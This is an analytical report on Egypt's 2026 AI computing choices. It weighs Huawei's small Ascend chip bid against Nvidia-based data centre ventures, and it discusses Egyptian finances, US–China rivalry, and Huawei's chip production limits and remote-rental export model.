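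The order is tiny by 2026 standards. The computing equipment at the New Carlisle data centre draws more than 300 times as much power. A gigawatt site built to Nvidia's design would hold 400,000 Rubins, with at least 1,700 times the computing power of the Egyptian order. Japan's national project with Nvidia is to have 27,500 Rubins. DeepSeek, a Huawei customer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one site in Inner Mongolia, 80 times the Egyptian order. The order is closer in size to a Shanghai cluster that Huawei and China Telecom opened in September, which has room for 1,024 of the chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

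### What a government could do with it

Egypt could run almost any open-weight model on this system. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, needs 500 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter and would fit in a single 950DT server, which has 768 gigabytes. A server of eight 910Bs has at most 512 gigabytes, which would leave too little memory to process users' requests, so the choice of inference chip would also affect how easily ministries could use the largest models.

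Adapting such models to Egyptian law or dialect would use little of the training cloud's capacity. Training an existing 30-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of new text would take about 20 minutes at 20 per cent utilisation. The chips would be idle much of the time unless universities, companies or the army also used them, or the government trained its own models from scratch. The government could train a model on the scale of the 30-day example if its engineers, or Huawei's, could keep 1,408 chips working together for a month. DeepSeek's experience is a reason to doubt that they would manage this at the first attempt, though a 30-billion-parameter model of a standard design would be much easier to train than R2 was.

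The Egyptian cloud would be too small to train a frontier model. One of Nvidia's product charts is based on a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. Even if only 300 billion of those parameters were active for each token, training would require 500 times as much compute as the 30-day example and take the Egyptian cloud about 40 years.

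## What has Egypt decided, and why does it deal with both sides?

By early December 2026, Egypt had not publicly awarded the tender Huawei had bid for. In the meantime, it had hosted Xi Jinping, opened talks with Nvidia and announced a large data centre that will use Nvidia chips. The announced projects are mostly private ventures that would sell computing to customers, while the tender is for the state's own use, so Egypt may well end up with both Huawei and Nvidia chips.

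### Xi's visit and the days after it

Xi landed in Cairo on the evening of 1 September and held talks with President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi the next day. *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi's Egypt Visit* (Hamzawy, 2026) reports that the two governments signed 25 agreements on matters including trade, technology and security. They also agreed to enlarge the Chinese–Egyptian economic zone at the Suez Canal and to do more of their trade in their own currencies. Lee quotes a promise to "expand cooperation" on AI and technology, but it commits neither government to buy or sell anything. The accounts of the visit do not list Huawei's bid among the agreements.

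The visit would have been a convenient time to announce a contract for Huawei, but no announcement came. This is only weak evidence about Egypt's intentions, because governments seldom publicly celebrate buying a surveillance system, and Egyptian officials may still have been comparing bids.

The communications minister, Raafat Hendy, then met a group of American data-centre developers. Al-Shorouk's *وزير الاتصالات يبحث مع هيكا داتا والتحالف الأمريكي إقامة منطقة لمراكز البيانات* (2026) reported the meeting on 3 September. Heka Data led the delegation, and the talks covered a large data centre and AI hub that would use Egypt's undersea cables, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*. Officials from the telecoms regulator and the state-controlled operator, Telecom Egypt, also attended.

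Nothing published connects this "US consortium" with the one that the State Department was trying to assemble. The State Department had approached chip and cloud companies about a specific government project, whereas Heka's partners are developers, who put up buildings and look for tenants. No agreement is known to have followed.

### The agreements of 8 September

On 8 September, Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric agreed to set up a venture called Africa Data Centres Egypt. It is to provide 20 megawatts of capacity over three years and eventually 200 (Tanner, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*). The communications ministry expects the venture to attract $200 million of foreign direct investment at first and $1 billion by completion. Vodafone will bring cloud services and business customers, Cassava will run the data centres,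 and Elsewedy, an Egyptian maker of cables and electrical equipment, will build the site and its power supply (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*).

Vodafone and Cassava signed a second agreement the same day for an "AI factory" within the project. The factory is the only part certain to use Nvidia chips, which Cassava can offer as Nvidia's official cloud partner in Africa. Customers will rent time on the chips instead of buying them. Neither the factory's size nor the number of chips is public. News reports tend to merge the two agreements. Lee, for example, describes a 200-megawatt facility "built on Nvidia technology".

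The budget also suggests much less than 200 megawatts of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that the largest sites cost about $44 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 20-megawatt site full of AI servers would cost $880 million, and a 200-megawatt site nearly $9 billion. In the first phase, the computing hardware alone would cost about $600 million, three times the announced sum, and cheap Egyptian land and labour would do little to reduce that. So either most of the capacity will hold ordinary servers, or someone will pay for the AI chips separately.

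The AFP report in Al-Bayan, *مصر تخطط لإنشاء مركز لبيانات الذكاء الاصطناعي بكلفة مليار دولار* (2026), gives $200 million as the cost of the first phase, which implies that this sum has to cover everything. If so, it would buy roughly 4.5 megawatts of AI computing, or about 1,800 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. That would still be about eight times the capacity of Huawei's offer at 16-bit precision, and 18 times at FP8.

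The expansion to 200 megawatts is a long way off. Africa's active data centres total 360 megawatts, according to an industry count that Williams cites. That count includes ordinary data centres, so the first 20 megawatts would equal 5.6 per cent of all active capacity, not of AI-ready capacity as he writes. As of 7 November, two months after the signing, he knew of no construction milestones or customer contracts. Cassava started installing Nvidia chips in South Africa nine months later than it had promised, so a delay in Egypt would not be surprising.

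### Did the deal go to Washington?

None of the project's three partners is American, although Lee presents it as a deal that "went to Washington". Vodafone is British, although the South African group Vodacom owns most of its Egyptian business and Telecom Egypt holds 45 per cent. Cassava is a pan-African group with its head office in London. The main American participants are Nvidia, which will sell the chips, and the US government, which has to license them. The US development finance agency invested in Cassava in 2024, but none of the reports on the Egyptian project mentions American public money for it.

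The timing makes it doubtful that the State Department's effort produced the deal. The partners signed 13 days after Bloomberg reported Huawei's bid, and three companies could hardly have gone from first talks to dividing up the work on power, construction and cloud services in that time. Nvidia was also expanding its business in Egypt before the story broke. In July it held a start-up event at the Grand Egyptian Museum and offered founders a way into its Inception programme, which provides credits for computing time and technical training (allAfrica's *Egypt* (2026)). American officials may have encouraged the partners or sped up the announcement, but nobody has reported that they did.

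Two days before the signing, Adeli (2026) suggested in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that the contest in Egypt might show whether Washington could compete with China's technology diplomacy. The agreements of 8 September are a poor test of that, because the private companies involved were looking for paying customers in Egypt and would probably have preferred Nvidia without any diplomacy. American officials can still be pleased, since their export programme is meant to produce such sales.

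### Egypt's other projects

On 21 September, Hendy met Paolo Guglielmini, Nvidia's vice-president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Al-Sayed, 2026, *وزير الاتصالات يبحث مع NVIDIA دعم الابتكار والذكاء الاصطناعي وتنمية المهارات*). Three days later, the ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia on AI, computing and digital skills, according to *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026). Such a memorandum usually records an intention to cooperate without obliging anyone to buy chips. Neither side is known to have signed it.

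Two more projects followed in November. Etisalat Business, an investment group called M Empire and the foundation Startup Egypt signed a memorandum on renting out computing time on GPUs inside Egypt. Veto's *وزير الاتصالات يشهد إطلاق خدمات الحوسبة بالمعالجات الرسومية (GPUaaS) في مصر* (2026) calls this the launch of the service in its headline, but the minister witnessed only the signing. The second project, reported a day later, is a $750 million AI data centre in the New Administrative Capital, which the government is building east of Cairo. XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026) attributes it to "US firms", but only Aedan Looking Glass is American. Its partner, Magnom Properties, is a developer with Saudi backing.

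An older project is sometimes linked to Huawei's bid. In June, before the bid was reported, the telecoms regulator licensed a subsidiary of the Egyptian construction group Hassan Allam to run data centres and cloud services. O'Grady reports in *Egypt approves major data centre project* that the company plans to spend $400 million on the first phase.

| Project | First reported | Furthest step known | Money named |
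|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan Allam data centre | June 2026 | Operating licence from the regulator | $400 million for the first phase |
| Government tender | August 2026 | Bid from Huawei | None |
| Heka Data hub | September 2026 | Meeting with the minister | None |
| Africa Data Centres Egypt, with the Nvidia AI factory | September 2026 | Signed agreements | $200 million, rising to $1 billion |
| Nvidia memorandum | September 2026 | Draft | None |
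| Etisalat Business GPU rental | November 2026 | Signed memorandum | None |
| Aedan and Magnom data centre | November 2026 | Partnership between the companies | $750 million |

The planned spending in the table totals $2.15 billion, using the later $1 billion figure for Africa Data Centres Egypt. No lender or investor is publicly known to have committed the money for any of the projects announced since September, and no one has reported AI chips arriving at any of the sites.

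### Where the tender stands

Nobody has reported that any of these projects replaces the tender. The Bloomberg story that Nieuws.nl carried as *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026) mentions Huawei's bid only as background to the Nvidia project. The projects also have different buyers from the tender. An army or police force using the tendered system would probably want to control its own machines, while Vodafone and Cassava are planning a commercial service for companies and researchers.

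The two could still overlap. Hendy calls the new site a "sovereign" data centre, meaning that data stays in Egypt under Egyptian law. A ministry could rent Nvidia chips there to run a public service. If enough ministries did so, Egypt could shrink the tender without cancelling it, because the government might need only a smaller system of its own, or just the part for the security services.

No award to Huawei or anyone else was publicly known by early December. Officials may still have made a decision, because contracts with a military use can stay secret and the communications ministry, which makes most of the announcements about AI, might not be in charge of this one. Haggag's *Egypt as a Middle Power* (2026), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes major policy under el-Sisi as coming from the presidency, with ministries mostly carrying it out. The armed forces also have wide autonomy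 over their budget. Hendy's enthusiasm for Nvidia is therefore limited evidence of what the state will choose for its own systems.

It is also unclear whether Washington has licensed any Nvidia chips for these projects. None of the announcements mentions a licence, but the US government normally keeps individual licences confidential, so the Commerce Department could have granted one without announcing it. It is at least as likely that no one has applied yet, since a venture without customer contracts may not know how many chips it needs or who the end user will be.

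### Debt, dollars and the canal

Egypt's public finances limit how it can pay for a data centre. Public debt had passed 90 per cent of GDP by 2024, and servicing it took 61 per cent of government revenue, according to Haggag. In 2023, a shortage of foreign currency had severely restricted imports. In March 2024, the government agreed an $8 billion deal with the International Monetary Fund after devaluing the pound by 60 per cent. Egypt needs foreign currency to import AI chips, whichever country supplies them, and a devaluation makes them more expensive in pounds.

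The Suez Canal used to be one of the main sources of that currency. Hamzawy writes that it has lost more than 60 per cent of its revenue because of the regional wars. This matches official figures, which show canal income falling from $10.25 billion in 2023 to $3.99 billion in 2024, the first full year of attacks on Red Sea shipping. Some traffic may since have returned. *China builds ‘soft power’ with Egypt as Jinping cultivates relationships* (Magdy, 2026) describes the canal as an important alternative for oil shipments while war disrupts the Strait of Hormuz.

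These pressures explain the 8 September project better than they explain Huawei's bid. If foreign companies build a data centre and rent it out, Egypt gains computing capacity and dollars without borrowing, which is presumably why the ministry described the project's value in terms of foreign direct investment. The tender, by contrast, would normally require the state to pay, though the sum would be modest. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, 2,008 Ascend chips would cost about $40 million, or $64 million after Huawei's price rise. Egypt lost that much canal income every two to four days in 2024. The government is building new cities, so it could afford the system even if the other components doubled or tripled the bill.

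Price may therefore matter less than the terms of payment. Huawei could offer supplier credit or help arrange a loan from a Chinese bank, and the agreement to trade in local currencies might let Egypt pay in yuan. Paying in yuan would help little without a loan, because Egypt sells far less to China than it buys and so earns few yuan. American companies are less free to make such offers unless the US government provides the finance.

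### Power, cables and customers abroad

Data centres also need electricity, and Egypt has been short of it for years. In the summers of 2023 and 2024, the government cut power to homes and shops in rotation, mainly because gas was short. Williams considers power supply the main risk to the 8 September project. He is probably right about the connection to the grid, because substations and transmission lines take years to build, and this may be why the partners brought in Elsewedy. National supply seems a smaller obstacle. Egypt's peak demand was about 40 gigawatts in the summer of 2025, so the first 20 megawatts would add 0.05 per cent, and the full 200 megawatts 0.5 per cent.

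Most of the undersea cables between Europe and Asia cross Egypt, so a data centre there could serve users on three continents with short delays. Hendy has called Egypt a main gateway to African technology markets, as Al-Dostor's *وزير الاتصالات* (2026) reported on the day he met Nvidia. A country that wants to sell computing abroad has a strong reason to buy Nvidia chips, because most foreign customers have written their software for CUDA. The government doesn't have to attract customers for its own systems, and its programmers can learn CANN if they must. Egypt could therefore end up with Nvidia chips for commercial use and Huawei chips for the state simply by choosing what suits each purpose.

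The national AI strategy is another reason for Egypt to want more computing power. El-Sisi's government adopted the strategy's second edition in January 2025, to run until 2030. It lists infrastructure among its main areas of work and sets targets of 30,000 AI specialists and more than 250 AI companies. In a speech about the new data centre, Hendy said that Egyptian developers had built their models within the limits of the computing available locally. He mentioned Karnak, an Egyptian large language model, and applications for health care and translation, according to Al-Dostor's *وزير الاتصالات يكشف خطة مصر لتعزيز السيادة الرقمية ومراكز البيانات* (2026).

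Hendy said in the same speech that his ministry was still preparing a separate data centre strategy, which would estimate how much storage and computing the state and the economy will need. Egypt therefore issued the tender and welcomed a $1 billion project before it had finished working out its requirements, which makes it harder to see the choice of suppliers as part of a settled plan.

### American arms and Chinese networks

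Egypt has depended on the United States for much of its military equipment since it made peace with Israel in 1979. It receives the second-largest share of US aid, after Israel, according to Haggag, and the military part has long been about $1.3 billion a year. In return, American forces get preferential passage through the Suez Canal and the use of Egyptian airspace. The aid gives Washington some influence over the tender. American officials could raise objections to Huawei chips in a military data centre during aid talks, and members of Congress could object more publicly.

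The same history gives Egypt a reason to want a second supplier. After the army removed the Muslim Brotherhood government in 2013, the Obama administration held back deliveries of fighter aircraft and other major weapons for more than a year. Haggag describes a lingering crisis of confidence in relations with Washington, and under el-Sisi Egypt has built ties with Russia, China and several European countries. Chips that need an American licence carry a similar risk, because Washington could refuse the next shipment or attach conditions on surveillance that a Chinese supplier would not. Installed Nvidia chips would keep working, but Egypt might be unable to add more or replace them.

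Buying from Huawei would carry a different risk, because US limits on its chip production could also delay spare parts. US policy could disrupt Egypt's supply from either company, though it would affect Huawei's deliveries less directly.

Huawei also benefits from having worked in Egypt for decades. Egyptian operators employ people who know its products, and its sales staff know the ministries. Its Cairo cloud region, which rents computing and storage to local customers, has engineers and offices that could support an Ascend cluster. The American companies that the State Department contacted would have a smaller presence in Egypt from which to arrange support for a government system. However, Huawei's Egyptian staff will know telecoms networks and cloud services better than CANN, so its advantage is greater for installation and maintenance than for training a model.

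### Bargaining or drift

Haggag sums up Egypt's foreign policy as "strategic partnership without strategic alignment". He argues that Egypt uses its location and its role as a mediator to draw money and support from several powers at once, while staying out of their quarrels. On this reading, Huawei's bid is useful to Egypt even if it fails, because American officials who fear a Chinese contract may offer finance, approve licences faster or ask fewer questions about how Egypt will use the chips.

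The State Department's calls to Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft fit this account, because they came after US officials learned of Huawei's bid. But there is no direct evidence that Egypt set out to provoke the calls, and it is not known whether Egyptian officials have asked for anything in return for turning Huawei down. An ordinary tender would also have attracted a Chinese bid and alarmed US officials.

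The main evidence for a drift towards China is the two countries' wider relationship. Magdy reports that China has invested more than $10 billion in Egypt and that trade between the two is about $20 billion a year, compared with $15.7 billion between Egypt and the United States. Egypt accepted an invitation to the BRICS group of emerging economies, supports China's claim to Taiwan, and in August hosted an air exercise in which Chinese J-16 fighters flew with Egypt's French-made Rafales. These are real changes, but the trade figures are weak evidence of allegiance because close American allies also buy heavily from China.

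Hamzawy has warned elsewhere that the United States is damaging its own standing in the region, but he concluded after Xi's visit that Egypt would not drop its partnership with Washington. He sees Egypt as "diversifying its partnerships" without tying itself to one patron. The AI announcements since September support his view. A government moving into China's camp would be unlikely to spend the three weeks after Xi's visit meeting American developers, launching an Nvidia data centre and preparing an agreement with Nvidia itself. Someone who thinks Egypt is drifting towards China could reply that these are commercial projects, and that Egypt's choice of supplier for the system that would hold its population database is a better indication of whom it trusts. That is a fair point, and it makes the unawarded tender for that system more informative than the larger projects around it.

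If Egypt chose Huawei over an American bid with comparable terms, the drift reading would become much more convincing. The same would be true of the bargaining reading if Egypt let the tender lapse after obtaining quick licences or American finance. An award to Huawei alongside a working Nvidia data centre would be harder to interpret, because it would fit both a government that was hedging and one whose army and communications ministry had each bought what they preferred. Egypt may also not be free to choose for much longer. Haggag warns that Washington could become less tolerant of allies that work with China and force Egypt to pick a side. A Huawei contract for military computing might prompt it to do so.

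## Can Huawei supply AI computing outside China?

Huawei makes enough AI chips to fill an order like Egypt's, which would take about half a day's production at its estimated 2026 rate. It cannot yet sell them widely abroad, because Chinese companies already want more than it produces. Its approaches to the Gulf, Thailand, South Korea and Latin America have not led to any publicly known sale. Since November 2026 it has been renting its newest chips to foreign customers, at least partly from a data centre in China.

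### Offers and sales

In 2025, Huawei offered its 910B chip to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but the response was weak. Bloomberg's sources described limited interest in the UAE, and Digital Watch reported that the state of the talks in Thailand was uncertain. Nvidia had struck several deals in the Gulf by then, so buyers there had little reason to take a few thousand older Chinese chips. No sale to any of the three countries is publicly known.

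Huawei widened its search in 2026. In March, it presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a cluster of its 950-series chips, to the world market at a trade show in Barcelona (Huawei, 2026). In July, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to launch its AI chips in South Korea in the fourth quarter. No Korean customer was publicly known by early December, with some weeks of the quarter left. South Korea would be a hard market to enter. Korean companies can get Nvidia chips, and US export controls prevent Huawei from buying the newest AI memory made by the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

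Huawei's plan for Latin America is less advanced, and the company would rent out the chips rather than sell them. Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in the region, said in June that the company was studying whether to put the 950 series into its own data centres there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). He gave no timeline and described the chips as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China. No such installation in Latin America is publicly known.

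Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave the clearest statement of policy in September 2026, when journalists at the company's annual conference in Shanghai asked him whether the 950 clusters would go abroad. He said the supply of Ascend chips was still far from meeting demand in China, so Huawei had no plan for a full expansion overseas. But he said a few countries badly needed the chips, and Huawei had run tests and supplied some, in very small quantities. The transcript is in 母's *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026).

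Xu's last remark is better evidence that Ascend chips have left China than any of the reported offers, because he would know and had no obvious reason to mention it. But he did not name the countries or the chip model, and "supplied" could mean a sale, a loaned test machine or equipment in one of Huawei's own foreign data centres. If some of these were sales, an Egyptian contract would not be Huawei's first export of Ascend chips. The remark is also consistent with the Egyptian bid, which is small enough for a company that says it is not expanding abroad in earnest.

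### From silicon wafer to finished chip

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC now makes most of their processors. A chip factory uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines instead and prints the most detailed layers in several passes. Each extra pass adds time, cost and another chance of error.

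Even with the extra passes, SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei therefore needs roughly twice as much silicon for the same circuitry, which means larger dies.

A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies, called the yield, is

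yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI imagines a factory in which 70 per cent of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres come out good. That implies a D of about 0.0026. At the same rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei's 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, for which the formula gives a yield of 18 per cent. The 950 series uses two dies of about 400, which raises it to 35 per cent. Since the smaller dies also take up less of the wafer, each wafer would provide more than three times as many good ones.

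SMIC does not publish its yields, so these percentages only illustrate why Huawei made the dies smaller. They also leave out faulty dies that chipmakers can salvage by switching off the defective part and selling the rest as a slower product. This common practice is probably one reason the 950DT comes in several grades.

Production is slow as well. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. Huawei promised to finish the Egyptian project within 12 months, so unless it has chips in stock, it would have to start the last wafers in the first four months of the contract.

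Huawei's AI chips compete with its phone processors for the same factories. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has acknowledged that China's advanced production lines cannot meet demand for both, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an older analysis, found that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small part of its capacity because phone processors made better business sense. The yield formula suggests this is because phone processors have smaller dies, which waste much less silicon per wafer.

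Memory is an even tighter limit than the processors. China's main producer of high-bandwidth memory, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce it. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on CXMT, on XMC, a smaller Chinese producer, and on smuggled memory.

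Huawei has responded by making two versions of its newest chip. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory. It is meant for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory and is better at producing the answer and at training. If The Next Web is right, Huawei offered Egypt the 950DT, which is the harder version for it to make.

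### How much of Huawei's output would Egypt take?

Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to independent estimates by SemiAnalysis (805,000) and Epoch AI (800,000). SemiAnalysis estimated its 2024 production at 507,000. Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025.

The figures for 2026 vary more. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips, which matches Huawei's own expectation as reported by The Wall Street Journal. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C and up to 1.6 million dies in total, enough for at most 800,000 chips at two dies each. Epoch AI's estimate is more recent and includes 750,000 of the 950PR. That chip uses ordinary memory, so Huawei can make it in numbers it may not have anticipated in the older plan.

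The table compares the 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid with these totals. The last four rows use Epoch AI's estimates, in which about 80,000 of the 950DTs depend on smuggled memory. Epoch AI considers that part of its estimates highly speculative.

| Output | Chips | Share that 2,008 chips would take |
|---|---|---|
| All Ascend chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 0.25% |
| All Ascend chips, 2026, older plan | 800,000 | 0.25% |
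| All Ascend chips, 2026 | 1,500,000 | 0.13% |
| 950 series only, 2026 | 1,070,000 | 0.19% |
| 950DT only, 2026 | 320,000 | 0.63% |
| 950DT with Chinese-made memory only, 2026 | 240,000 | 0.84% |

Huawei could therefore supply Egypt without much strain on its total output. The 1,408 training chips would take 0.44 per cent of the year's 950DTs, or 0.59 per cent of those with Chinese-made memory. If Egypt took 910Bs for inference, they would affect current production even less. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes no 910Bs, so Huawei would presumably draw them from stock.

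Delivery dates are a bigger worry than these percentages. Xu said in September that clusters built on the 950DT were still being tested and that volume supply should begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 may therefore overstate the number of chips customers receive in 2026, and Egypt would be seeking chips at the same time as Huawei's largest Chinese customers.

A few more orders of this size would be easy to fill, but a large national project would not. Supplying as many chips as Japan's project with Nvidia, which has 27,500, would take about 9 per cent of a year's output of 950DTs. Doing the same work would take far more, because the 950DT is much weaker than Nvidia's Rubin. In rated computing power, Huawei's whole output for 2026 equals about 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. That is just under 4 per cent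 of Nvidia's total, and only 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

### The cost of a chip sent abroad

Every Ascend chip Huawei sends to Egypt is one fewer for the Chinese AI companies waiting for them. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that no more of that model were available. Reuters, cited by 虎嗅网, found that quoted prices for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, while the price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Xu says Huawei has delivered more than 1,000 clusters of 384 chips each, which amounts to at least 384,000 chips. The Egyptian order would be equivalent to about five of these clusters.

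DeepSeek alone plans to install 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, equal to half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Epoch AI also describes a single building in the Horinger New Area, also in Inner Mongolia, that can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips and is due to use the 950 series. New US restrictions in November on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips will probably add to demand for Huawei's chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the restrictions to hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of domestic alternatives, according to ServerNews.

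At the prices used earlier, Egypt's chips would bring Huawei only $40 million to $64 million, roughly 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the $12 billion in AI chip revenue it expects for 2026. Huawei might earn less from them than it would at home if it set its Egyptian price before the latest increases. A large customer that cannot get enough Ascend chips also has a reason to buy more from Huawei's rivals. ByteDance has bought AI chips this year from Iluvatar, a smaller Chinese designer.

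Skilled engineers are scarce too. An Egyptian government team would have less experience than DeepSeek, which needed Huawei's help with model training. Chinese AI companies also want the engineers who could support the Egyptian team.

In return, Huawei would gain a working system to show other governments. A ministry in Kenya or Indonesia that is considering Ascend chips currently has no comparable buyer to ask about them, and officials who spend public money on an untried system take a personal risk. Huawei would also learn how its equipment performs with foreign power supplies and staff, and with spare parts that must come from far away. A first contract would have political value too, because Huawei is leading what The Straits Times calls a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology.

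Supplying chips to Egypt would do little to improve CANN, Huawei's chip software. CANN improves mainly when demanding users push the chips hard and expose faults, and those users are in China. DeepSeek, for example, has released code libraries that let programmers write for Ascend and Nvidia chips through the same Python interface, 虎嗅网 reports. An Egyptian ministry running a standard model would benefit from this work but add little to it, so Huawei would improve its products more by sending the chips to DeepSeek.

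One or two small foreign orders look worthwhile for Huawei. They would use a fraction of a per cent of its output and give it a foreign reference customer. A tenth order would divert just as many chips but add much less prestige. This may be why Xu ruled out a full overseas expansion in September, even though news of the bid in Egypt had come out only weeks earlier.

### Renting instead of shipping

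Huawei can also sell computing to foreigners without sending them any chips. A data centre in China runs the model, and the customer's requests and the answers travel over undersea cables. Digital Watch reported that in 2025 Huawei was already offering foreign customers remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a cluster in China built from 384 of its 910C chips.

Serving foreign customers from data centres in China suits a company that is short of chips. The same chip can serve a Thai company in the morning and a Chinese one in the afternoon, while a chip installed in Cairo for an Egyptian ministry would sit idle at night and whenever the ministry had no work for it. Huawei's engineers are also nearby, and the company can take the capacity back when a contract ends. The customer does not have to build a data centre or own hardware that loses its value within a few years. However, the customer's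 data goes to China, and the supplier or either government could cut off the service.

Chinese officials call one form of this trade "token export", since AI companies commonly charge by the token. The southern port of Shantou completed a trial of the whole process in April 2026, and users in parts of Southeast Asia began using AI services there, according to Invest in China's *Tokens are China's next goldmine*. An article from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, republished by Alwihda Info as *Shantou Drives AI Token Export Boom* (2026), links the business to AI-powered toys. A talking toy could get its answers to a child's questions from Shantou without the toy's owner knowing.

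In mid-November a much more powerful cluster, built with 950DT chips and meant for foreign customers, opened in Shantou. Huawei and several other Chinese companies developed it for about 1 billion yuan ($150 million), ServerNews reports, citing the *South China Morning Post*. Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry operates the cluster, which stands beside a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. ServerNews calls it Huawei's first "export" cluster, although the chips stay in China and foreign customers use them remotely.

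The number of chips in Shantou and the names of its customers are not public. As a rough guess, if half the budget was spent on 950DTs at $20,000 to $32,000 each, the cluster would have about 2,300 to 3,800 of them, somewhat more than Huawei offered Egypt. That many could serve a medium-sized model to tens of thousands of people at once, though a new cluster may have far fewer users than that.

Huawei's own cloud service is separate from the Shantou project. Huawei planned to launch it in China on 30 September and in the rest of the world on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the overseas launch took place on time. Customers can rent time on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Huawei designed the service to keep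 a training run going for 40 days and to restart it within 10 minutes of a failure.

Huawei has opened this service to customers abroad, but TechNode has not reported where the machines are or named a foreign customer. The machines are most likely in China. Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai cluster has room for exactly 1,024 of these chips, and supplies are so short that Huawei would have little reason to spread them across its foreign data centres. Mark Chen's comments in June also suggest that Huawei had not yet settled the question for Latin America. No 950-series cluster outside China is publicly known, though small installations may exist, since Xu mentioned supplying a few countries.

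The service could replace part of what Huawei offered to build for Egypt. Training a 30-billion-parameter model, the example used earlier, would take about 42 days on 1,024 chips, close to the 40 days that Huawei advertises. Egypt could rent a cluster for six weeks instead of buying 1,408 chips that might be little used afterwards. The training text would be mostly public, so sending it to China would matter less than sending citizens' records. A government would be much less willing to run a police system, especially one connected to its population database, on rented machines abroad, so it would still want inference chips at home.

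Huawei could also take a middle course and install its own chips in a data centre in the customer's country. Its Cairo cloud region could serve Egyptian ministries this way, keeping their data in Egypt. Huawei would have to ship the chips, but it would still own them and could rent spare capacity to other customers in the region. It is considering much the same arrangement in Latin America.

### The telecoms precedent

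The main reason to take Huawei's small foreign offers seriously is its history in telecoms. In the early 1990s the company sold telephone exchanges to small Chinese towns that foreign suppliers had neglected. Later in the decade it moved into Russia and Africa, and by 2005 it was winning more business abroad than at home. Buyers who started with a cheap exchange or a few base stations often later bought whole networks.

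State credit helped Huawei sell abroad. In 2004 the China Development Bank, a state-owned lender, opened a $10 billion credit line for Huawei's foreign customers, and in 2009 it raised the limit to $30 billion. Typically, the bank lends to a foreign operator, which uses the loan to pay Huawei and repays it over many years, so the operator can build a network before it has any subscribers. European and American suppliers also had support from export credit agencies, but few could arrange loans on that scale for poor countries.

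Egypt partly fits this pattern, since Huawei is seeking a small first order there in a market that American AI companies had neglected. A Chinese loan would also appeal to Egypt, although no loan for this project is publicly known. South Korea does not fit at all, because it is a rich market with strong local companies. A plan to start there suggests that Huawei is pursuing whatever interest it can find.

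The biggest difference between AI chips and telecoms is supply. When Huawei was expanding its network business, it could buy components from American companies and have its chips made in Taiwan, so it could make ten times as many base stations if a country ordered them. Today a loan from Beijing could solve Egypt's shortage of money, but it would not get Huawei any more of the memory its AI chips need. Credit would mainly affect which foreign customer got the few chips Huawei could spare.

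Huawei also won telecoms contracts by undercutting its rivals, with equipment that came to match theirs. But it has been raising the prices of its AI chips, and their technical gap with Nvidia's is growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to have about 7 times the rated speed of Huawei's in 2026 and 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei can make up for some of this by linking more chips together, but this uses more electricity and more of its limited chip output.

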